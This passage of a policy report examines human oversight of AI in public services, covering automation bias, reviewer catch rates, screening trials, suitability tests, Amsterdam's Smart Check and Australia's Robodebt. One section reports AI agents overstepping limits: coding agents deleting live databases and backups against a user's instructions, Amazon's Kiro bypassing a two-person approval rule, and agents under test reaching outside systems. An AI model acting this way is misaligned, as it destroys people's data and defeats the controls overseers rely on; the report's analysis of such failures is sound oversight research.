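Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer may miss a problem because the system gave no warning, or follow the system's advice even though other evidence contradicts it. For example, a benefits officer might overlook a missing payslip because the AI didn't flag it, or approve a demand for payment that the AI recommended even though a payslip in the file shows that the claimant owes nothing.

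Training doesn't reliably prevent this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, includes a trial in which physicians trained to understand AI were still misled by a model's wrong advice. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were explicitly told to verify the system's output.

But people also make the opposite mistake, trusting their own knowledge too much. Of the statements the fact-checkers were certain were false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have added 0.1. In Sánchez's review, physicians scored 76% on written diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. That is a single trial with an old model, but the physicians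 plainly left a lot of good advice unused.

An agency that only warns its officers about automation bias could therefore make them override more correct results. It first needs to find out whether its officers more often accept wrong results or override correct ones.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, which leaves people with the hardest parts and less practice at the whole job. The overseer also has to judge a machine that the organisation installed because it does the job better than people. Green summarises her view of this as "an impossible task".

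There is some evidence that doctors who routinely use AI lose skill at colonoscopy, in which they look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. According to Sánchez, a randomised trial found that AI assistance raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a separate study, the share when doctors worked without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had been using AI routinely. The second study only compared results before and after, so something else may have caused the drop. If AI did cause it, a hospital that adopted AI would find more adenomas while the system worked, but fewer than before whenever it failed.

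The number of files adds to the difficulty. Suppose the time an officer spends on a file is proportional to the file's cost, so 20 officers can check what 50 used to review. Each would check 5,000 files a year, or about 22 a working day, and on average fewer than one of those 22 would contain a wrong demand. An officer could approve every file unread, finish sooner, and still be right 97% of the time.

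With AI agents, people may approve many small steps within a single task, which makes it more tempting to approve without reading. Nesta's installers clicked through approvals this way, but that was one small trial and doesn't show how common the habit is among people who use agents every day. An organisation can collect its own figures fairly easily by recording how long each approval takes and whether the person opened the relevant file.

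### When reviewers can learn

People may also do badly in experiments because they get no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reexamined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. The typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

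With feedback, combinations did slightly better than the better of the person and the AI alone, and without it they did slightly worse, though neither effect was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when people saw the AI's explanations. Combinations then did 0.31 standard deviations worse without feedback and about 0.3 better with it. A plausible reason is that an explanation can sound convincing even when it is wrong, so people need to see some results before they know which explanations to believe.

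Berger and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are correlational, since none of the studies varied feedback on purpose. The second result also rests on only 24 of the 370 effects. Even so, the original analysis may underestimate reviewers who do the same job for years and learn how their cases turned out.

The benefits agency's officers wouldn't get this feedback automatically. An appeal might come months after the officer approved the demand, if it came at all. The agency would have to send them the results of its expert audits while the officers still remember the files.

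### A trial where the combination worked

The best evidence for mixed control comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI support. The software scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains.

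*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results, including interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear scan and the next scheduled one. The figures for cancers found at screening and for workload come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez summarises.

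| | Two radiologists, no AI | Radiologists with AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | Standard | 44% lower |

The radiologists found more cancers with about half the work and no more false alarms. The result for interval cancers is less certain. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer of them, but the true figure could be from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI support wasn't more than 20% worse, and it did. It didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or whether some of the extra cancers would never have harmed anyone.

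MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't. Its result is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues, who also found that AI usually helps people do better than they would alone. No group in the trial had its scans read only by the AI, so the trial doesn't show whether radiologists using the AI did better or worse than the AI would have done alone.

The design probably helped. The software was used mainly to select which mammograms a second radiologist would read, and it couldn't clear a woman by itself. In a separate comparison of software versions, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, so second readings were concentrated on the mammograms with most of those cancers. It gave that score to only 45% of interval cancers, so most of them would have had just one reader under MASAI's rule, although some may not have been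 visible at screening.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, protected the radiologists' independence more strictly. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score passed a set level, the scan went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading. It can't cause automation bias in the first reading, but it doesn't save the radiologists any of that work.

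Mixed control isn't always necessary for good screening. Sánchez also describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which an AI system looked for eye disease with no specialist checking its results. It found 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. Both figures met the targets agreed in advance with the US regulator.

### Checklists or experiments

The EU AI Act doesn't say how to tell whether the oversight it requires is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test this. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether the reviewer has taken a training course. Or researchers could have reviewers oversee the system for a set time and measure how many bad outputs they notice and whether they override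 the right outputs.

A small company can complete a checklist cheaply, without hiring a psychologist. But the benefits agency could tick every item while its officers approved 22 files a day without reading them. Under Article 14, reviewers should be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but the trained physicians in Sánchez's review show that awareness may not be enough. The article also doesn't mention the opposite problem of people overriding correct results.

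Experiments measure what matters, but they are expensive and the results may not apply in another workplace. An organisation may also need to repeat them when it updates the system or hires new reviewers. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when the checklist doesn't give a clear answer. It would be better to decide whether to run one based on the stakes. If the reviewer is the main reason a regulator allows a dangerous system, the organisation should have to test the reviewer, even if the checklist results look good.

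Green suggests testing oversight on members of the public first, because they are cheap to recruit, and then on the professionals who will do the job. The second step is essential because a safeguard designed for the public could easily fail with professionals. The fact-checkers, who were members of the public, gave the AI roughly the right weight but were overconfident about their own knowledge, while the radiologists mostly undervalued the AI.

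The EU also requires two people to separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. If each person catches half of the false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 75%. If the same false matches fool both of them, they still catch only half. Finding out which case is closer to the truth requires a test.

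### What the benefits agency should measure

The catch rate that officers need rises quickly if they also add wrong demands of their own.

| Reviews in which the officer adds a wrong demand | Share of the AI's mistakes the officer must catch |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| 0.2% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 43% |
| 1% | 60% |
| 2% | 93% |

The agency therefore has to measure both numbers. In the trial of 5,000 old files, the AI would make about 150 mistakes. If officers caught half of them, the agency could be fairly confident that the true catch rate was between 42% and 58%. If officers also added wrong demands in 0.5% of files, the true figure would probably be between 0.3% and 0.7%. They would then need to catch between 37% and 50% of the AI's mistakes, so they would probably pass, but not by much.

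Officers are likely to be more careful in a trial than during routine work in their second year. After the launch, the agency could mix 500 old files, each containing a known mistake, into the year's work and block those demands from being sent. Checking these files would cost $6,000 and measure the catch rate to within about four percentage points. The mistakes should be ones the AI really made, because officers may find invented ones easier to spot. Telling officers about the mistakes afterwards would also give them the feedback that reviewers usually lack.

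Planted files are more informative than the override rates that Singapore advises organisations to track. An officer with an override rate of zero is probably not reading the files. But if the AI gets 3% of files wrong, an officer who overrides 3% of its results at random has the same rate as one who catches every mistake.

The agency should record which mistakes officers catch as well as how many. An officer who catches only a fifth of mistakes is below the threshold on average, but would still be worth paying if that fifth included most of those that would otherwise cause people to lose their homes.

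If the officers fail the test, the agency can give them a narrower job before it gives up on oversight. As the first view suggests, they could check only the 20,000 proposed demands. They could cancel a demand but not create one, so they couldn't add any wrong demands. About 15% of these files would contain a wrong demand, compared with 3% of all files, so officers would have more reason to stay alert. The checks would cost $240,000 a year and pay for themselves if officers stopped 160 wrong demands, just over 5% of the AI's mistakes.

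The drawback is that officers would sometimes cancel a demand for money that a claimant owes. A benefits agency can write off some debts without hurting anyone badly, but a hospital can't use the same rule in cancer screening, because a doctor who may only cancel the AI's warnings can still cancel a correct one and send home a woman who has cancer.

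## Do the tests foresee harm and change decisions?

A suitability test is worth doing only if different assessors reach similar answers, those answers match the harm that later occurs, and somebody acts on them. Checking such a test is harder than checking reviewers, whom an agency can test by planting files with known mistakes in their work. The result of a suitability test is a forecast about a system that hasn't been built, and if the answer is no, there will be no system whose effects can be compared with the forecast.

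### How well assessors agree

Most of the tests ask someone to judge how autonomous a system is and how much harm it could do. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tested whether ordinary people can do this. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports that 361 US users of Mechanical Turk made 1,831 classifications of real AI systems, such as missile defence and credit scoring, after reading a short description of each. Each participant used one of four frameworks.

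| Framework | What people classified | Options for autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A | Autonomy and impact | High, medium, low, none |
| B | Autonomy and impact | Significant, some, minimal |
| C | Autonomy and impact | Action, decision, perception |
| D | Nine features, including autonomy, impact, sector and type of data | High, medium, low, none |

The options in Framework C describe what the system does without a person. With action autonomy, the system decides and acts. With decision autonomy, it recommends an action that a person carries out. With perception autonomy, it only flags information.

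Aiken called answers consistent if at least 65% of people chose the same level. By that standard, answers were consistent on 51% of features with Framework D and 44% with Framework C. Framework D did better only because it included easier questions, such as which industry uses the system. On autonomy and impact alone, the two frameworks scored almost the same.

People judged impact much better than autonomy. With Framework C, the average person matched the experts on 73% of impact levels but only 48% of autonomy levels. Guessing would have matched about a third. If the two judgements are independent, people would get both right for about 35% of systems. With Framework D, people agreed on the autonomy level of just one system, a tool that predicts how drugs interact. Of those who rated it, 76% chose medium autonomy, while the experts had chosen low.

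CSET gave a rubric, a short summary of the levels, to only some users of Framework A. Those without the rubric gave significantly fewer consistent and accurate answers. CSET didn't repeat this comparison for the other frameworks.

These results are better evidence about outsiders, who read only a paragraph about each system, than about the team proposing one, which knows far more. Only 11 government officials answered the survey, too few for Aiken to report their results. But the experts also disagreed with each other about some systems, so greater knowledge doesn't guarantee agreement.

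Practice and clear definitions probably help more. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two researchers separately sorted 139 AI incidents into low and high autonomy. Their agreement was 0.95, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their task was easier than that of CSET's users because they chose between only two levels, had developed the definitions together and could read news reports of what went wrong.

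A suitability test should therefore include questions about particular actions, such as "Can the system send a demand before an officer approves it?" This has a clear answer, unlike "Is its autonomy medium or high?" A government could also have two teams separately complete the same questionnaire for the same proposal. In Canada, this would show how often one team rates a system Level II or lower while the other rates it Level III or higher, where the officer becomes compulsory.

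### Which harms companies warn about

Agreement is of little use if everyone overlooks the same harm. There is little direct evidence on whether suitability tests predict harm, but companies' warnings to investors offer a rough comparison. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked, for each of 1,901 AI incidents, whether a company responsible had already named that type of risk.

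A company that warns about many risks will match some incidents by chance. To estimate how many, they also shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year.

| Type of incident | Company had already named the risk | Expected after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 45% | 45% |
| System failures, such as false information, crashes or security flaws | 62% | 54% |
| Social harms, such as disinformation or damage to the news media | 1% | 29% |

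The 62% for system failures is only a little higher than the 54% companies would have achieved if their warnings had nothing to do with the type of incident. They did far worse on social harms.

Companies may well have foreseen some of the social harms but left them out because the filings are for investors. Disinformation may cost a company nothing even if it damages an election. So the study is weak evidence about what companies know, but it does show what they write down when they assess their own risks for shareholders. An agency that fills in its own suitability test has a similar reason to think of lawsuits and wasted money before it thinks of claimants.

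Many of the warnings were also too vague to guide a decision. The warning matched to Bing Chat making things up in long conversations was a sentence in Microsoft's filing, "AI algorithms may be flawed." The same sentence in a benefits agency's assessment would technically cover every wrong demand the agency sent. In a sample of 94 matches between warnings and incidents, one AI model judged that 40% relied on general statements like this, and another judged that 46% did.

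Companies that used somebody else's system did worst, having named the risk in 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for companies that provided the system. An agency that buys its AI is in the same position, so it should get the vendor's list of known failures before it completes a test. Only 1% of the incidents led a company to revise its warning to specifically reflect what had happened.

### Does more autonomy cause more harm?

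The view that autonomy should fall as possible harm rises would be easier to defend if data showed that autonomous systems cause more harm. Two collections of incidents seem relevant, but they support opposite conclusions.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues studied 695 incidents in which an AI agent failed the people using or encountering it. In 65.2% of them the agent had low autonomy, with a person taking part at each step, and in 34.8% it had high autonomy. These percentages don't show which kind is safer, because nobody knows how often people use each. If people used both equally often, low-autonomy agents would have almost twice as many incidents per use, but if they used low-autonomy agents 100 times as often, high-autonomy agents would have about 53 times as many. Wang, Zhu and colleagues say that their counts describe what people reported, not how common failures are.

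Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) seem to find the reverse in *The Agent Incident Registry*. Among 336 records in which a generative AI system took an action, the share involving actual harm was 8% for assistants, 8% for systems that needed approval, 24% for partly autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones.

However, the registry mixes real failures with weaknesses that security researchers found before anybody got hurt. Of its 487 records, 285 are researchers' findings and demonstrations, and only 5 of those involved harm. The other 202 are attacks and accidents in real use, and 179 of those involved harm. The group of systems that needed approval contains only two records of real attacks or accidents, while the fully autonomous group has 33. The rising percentages could therefore reflect what researchers choose to study. Kumar and colleagues make the same point and don't claim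 that autonomy caused the harm.

The incidents are more useful for showing how failures change with the level of autonomy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found 12 types of failure, and every type occurred at both levels of autonomy. When autonomy is low, the user often sees the bad result and can ignore it, but a system with high autonomy may finish doing the damage before anyone looks, as when a coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. If a test only leads the team to lower the level of autonomy, the team still has a different set of failures to prepare for.

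Planned limits on an AI agent can fail in practice. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database even though the user had told it to change nothing. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access rights and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes. In 2026, AI agents under test reached real outside systems. An assessor should ask what would block a forbidden action if the agent attempted it, and treat an instruction to the agent as a weak safeguard.

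### Deciding before anyone knows

Better assessors would still face the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what harm it will do. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The dilemma affects people who want to test first as well as those who would build by default, because an early test has to predict effects that don't exist yet.

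Collingridge advised decision-makers to assume they would make mistakes, choose options that are easy to correct, and keep looking for errors afterwards. He didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem.

For a suitability test, that means asking how hard it would be to abandon the whole system, as well as to undo one decision. The benefits agency can refund a wrong demand quite easily. But if it dismisses all 50 officers and turns off the AI two years later, nobody will be left to do the reviews. Keeping ten officers practiced at reviews would cost $600,000 a year, about a fifth of the $2.9 million the agency saves by letting the AI work alone. Whether that is good value depends on how likely the agency is to need them, but a test that covers only individual decisions would leave this question out.

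### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam spent several years trying to build a fair welfare algorithm, tested it with unusual care, and then abandoned it. Caseworkers there check welfare applications for irregularities and can pass them to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

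In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first look. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The team chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city's entry *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch Algorithm Register lists assessments of data protection, human rights and the impact of AI. It also describes three human steps after the model flagged an application: one employee checked whether it was worth investigating, a second investigated, and a third made the decision. The city also wrote work instructions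 to discourage automation bias, and trained staff to use the model's results.

The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents welfare recipients, did not. Its objections persuaded the city to use fewer facts about applicants. In March 2022 the council called for the experiment to end, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued it.

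Amsterdam tried its welfare fraud model on past applications, with investigators checking the results but taking no action against anyone. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's error rates by nationality.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
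| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. A model generally can't treat groups equally on all of these measures when the groups really differ in how often their applications need investigating. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is reasonable, but it is also political, so a city can't settle it with a questionnaire.

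To reduce the bias, the team gave some past cases more weight in training and others less. This removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities, though it widened a gap between full-time parents and everyone else. The city then used the model on live applications for about three months in mid-2023.

The bias came back in the opposite direction. Smart Check was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, while the chance that a flagged application needed investigating hardly changed. In November 2023 the city announced it would shelve the project.

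The training data may have been part of the problem. More than half of the cases in it were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flag only about 7% of people. Suppose a model catches 70% of the cases that need investigating and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. Its flags are right 70% of the time if half of all cases need investigating, but only about 15% of the time if 7% do. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have stopped the model from flagging too many people by raising the score needed for a flag, but finds the new bias harder to explain.

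None of the formal assessments stopped Smart Check. The city stopped it after a team compared its results with goals the city had written down beforehand, knowing it would have to cancel the project if it couldn't correct the bias. This is good evidence for setting a threshold in advance and running a trial, but weaker evidence for paper assessments, which three expert bodies had approved. The welfare recipients on the council were right that the city should stop, although they objected to the idea itself and hadn't predicted this particular failure.

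The benefits agency can learn from the pilot's design too. Smart Check's corrected version had done well on old cases, so passing a trial on 5,000 old files wouldn't prove that the agency's AI was ready. The city also let the model replace caseworkers completely during the pilot, so it had no current human results to compare with the model's. Sending a random half of applications to caseworkers could have shown whether the model was worse than they were. The city's earlier check had found that caseworkers were biased too, mostly against women and Dutch applicants, and stopping Smart Check didn't address that bias.

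### Australia's Robodebt

In the Robodebt case, an organisation got the right answer and ignored it. Like the invented agency, the Australian scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Its central method was income averaging, in which the government took a person's yearly income from the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported when claiming.

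Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while on benefits. Their average is $1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden $1,000 each time they claimed. Under the scheme, they then had to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before.

The government ran the scheme in various forms from 2015 until November 2019, when it stopped raising debts based only on averages. In 2020 it agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. A Royal Commission, a powerful type of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, but that the proposal ministers considered the next year didn't make this clear.

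An early test would have needed only a few questions, any of which could have exposed the problem before any debt notices were sent. Testers could have asked whether the law uses yearly or fortnightly income, how the method's results compare with payslips when staff apply it to 500 old cases, and who has to find the evidence if the calculation is wrong.

But those questions might never have come up under a test that applied only to AI, because averaging is simple arithmetic. Canada's rules avoid this gap by covering ordinary software that replaces someone's judgement. One of the questions had already been answered, so another form might have made no difference unless someone outside the project had to see the legal advice before approving the project.

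Robodebt also weakens the case for correcting problems later. Newspapers were full of complaints by January 2017, within months of the scheme's expansion, but it continued for almost three more years. The government quickly found out that people were disputing their debts, but it took much longer to get anyone with the power to stop the scheme to do so.

### What usually makes organisations stop

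Researchers have begun to study the systems that organisations abandon. In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues collected 61 cases of public bodies pausing or cancelling automated systems. Common reasons included doubts inside the agency about whether the system worked, court cases, journalists' investigations and public campaigns. In *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), Johnson, Moharana and colleagues analysed 40 cases and described a typical sequence. Someone discovers a harm, works out its cause and publicises it, then the organisation responds and eventually decides whether to abandon the system.

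In that sequence, people usually discover the harm before they decide to stop. These studies show that many unsuitable systems get past whatever checks exist. But they can't show that early tests fail, because a project that a team drops after a two-hour meeting leaves no lawsuit or news story for researchers to find.

Canada's published assessments also can't show whether the questionnaire has ever halted a project. A department has to publish its results before a system goes into use, so a project that it cancels after the first questionnaire may never appear. The published assessments also cover few of the government's tools. In 2024 a research register led from Western University in Ontario listed 303 automated tools across the federal government, when the government had published only 18 impact assessments. Many of the tools don't help make decisions about people and some are older than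 the directive, so the difference doesn't mean that departments broke the rules 285 times.

*AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, argues that public-sector AI systems in the UK currently face no meaningful scrutiny. It counts more than 1,500 government AI contracts, worth a reported £3.35 billion. The Open Rights Group campaigns for digital rights, so it has an interest in stressing gaps in scrutiny. Departments also ask some hard questions in private, for example when a project needs spending approval. But if the public can't see those questions or the answers, it can't check whether the group is wrong.

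Two of the report's proposals would fill gaps in the tests described so far. A *sunset clause* would make approval of a high-risk system expire unless someone renewed it. *Use-case authorisation* would approve a system for one stated use, and an agency would need new approval for any other. The benefits agency could then check last year's payments with its AI, but it would need another test before using the same software to predict who will commit fraud.

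### Who fills in the test and who can refuse

In most of the tests, the team that wants the system also answers the questions. This makes sense because that team knows the most about the data, the software and the work, but it also has the most to lose if the system is rejected. In Canada, a department answers its own questionnaire, and only the riskiest projects need approval from ministers. Under the US memorandum M-25-21, an agency's own chief AI officer can waive the safeguards.

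Amsterdam's Participation Council, by contrast, had no stake in the project's success but could only advise. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told Pulitzer Center that the council would probably never have supported Smart Check. If he is right, giving such a council a veto would amount to banning these systems, including any that would treat its members better than caseworkers do.

A middle course would be to let the affected people demand evidence. The benefits agency could let a claimants' panel require a trial on old files, choose which groups the agency compares and require a public answer to its objections. An official from another department who doesn't share in the savings could make the final decision. This official would also see any legal advice, a step that might have stopped Robodebt in 2015.

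Outsiders can be too cautious, because they get the blame if a system goes wrong and no credit if it goes well. The agency should therefore tell the official about the harm the existing arrangement does, including the 4,000 wrong demands that its officers already send each year.

### Records that would settle the question

Governments could learn fairly cheaply whether suitability tests work, but they would have to keep different records from the ones they keep now.

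| Record | What it would help show |
|---|---|
| A dated forecast of error rates and types of harm | Whether the test predicts what happens |
| The autonomy a team proposed and the autonomy it received | Whether the test changes designs |
| Refused and abandoned projects, with reasons | Whether the test stops anything |
| The number of decisions made at each level of autonomy | How often harm occurs per decision |
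| Mistakes found in a random sample of decisions | Harm that nobody complained about |
| Dates of the first warning, the first report to someone with power to act, and the end of the system | How long correction takes |

The second record matters because a test can be useful without leading a team to cancel a project. If a team planned full autonomy but ended up having an officer check the doubtful cases, a count of cancelled projects would not include that change.

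Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check leaves out the most valuable information, the pilot's results and the reason for stopping. It marks the system as out of use but still lists its expected advantages, including that it would be better than staff at selecting which applications to investigate. Another city that found the entry could conclude that Smart Check was a good idea.

Companies have a stronger reason to stay silent, because a written record of a harm can help somebody sue them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, gives this as a reason why companies don't share their records. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents they studied. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) sets out choices that could affect how much gets reported, such as whether reporting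 is compulsory, whether people can report anonymously and what happens after a report. Anonymous reporting would probably reveal more failures, but anonymous reports are harder to match with the forecast in a particular system's test.

Even with good records, it would be hard to tell whether strict tests prevent harm, because risky projects tend to get the strictest tests and may cause more harm than other projects even if the tests work well. A government could get around this by choosing at random which borderline projects receive a full test and which receive a short one. If the full test halved the share of projects that cause serious harm, from 10% to 5%, the government would need about 870 projects to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Few governments have that many, so most would have to pool their results with others or measure something more common than serious harm,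 such as a gap between a system's forecast and actual error rates.
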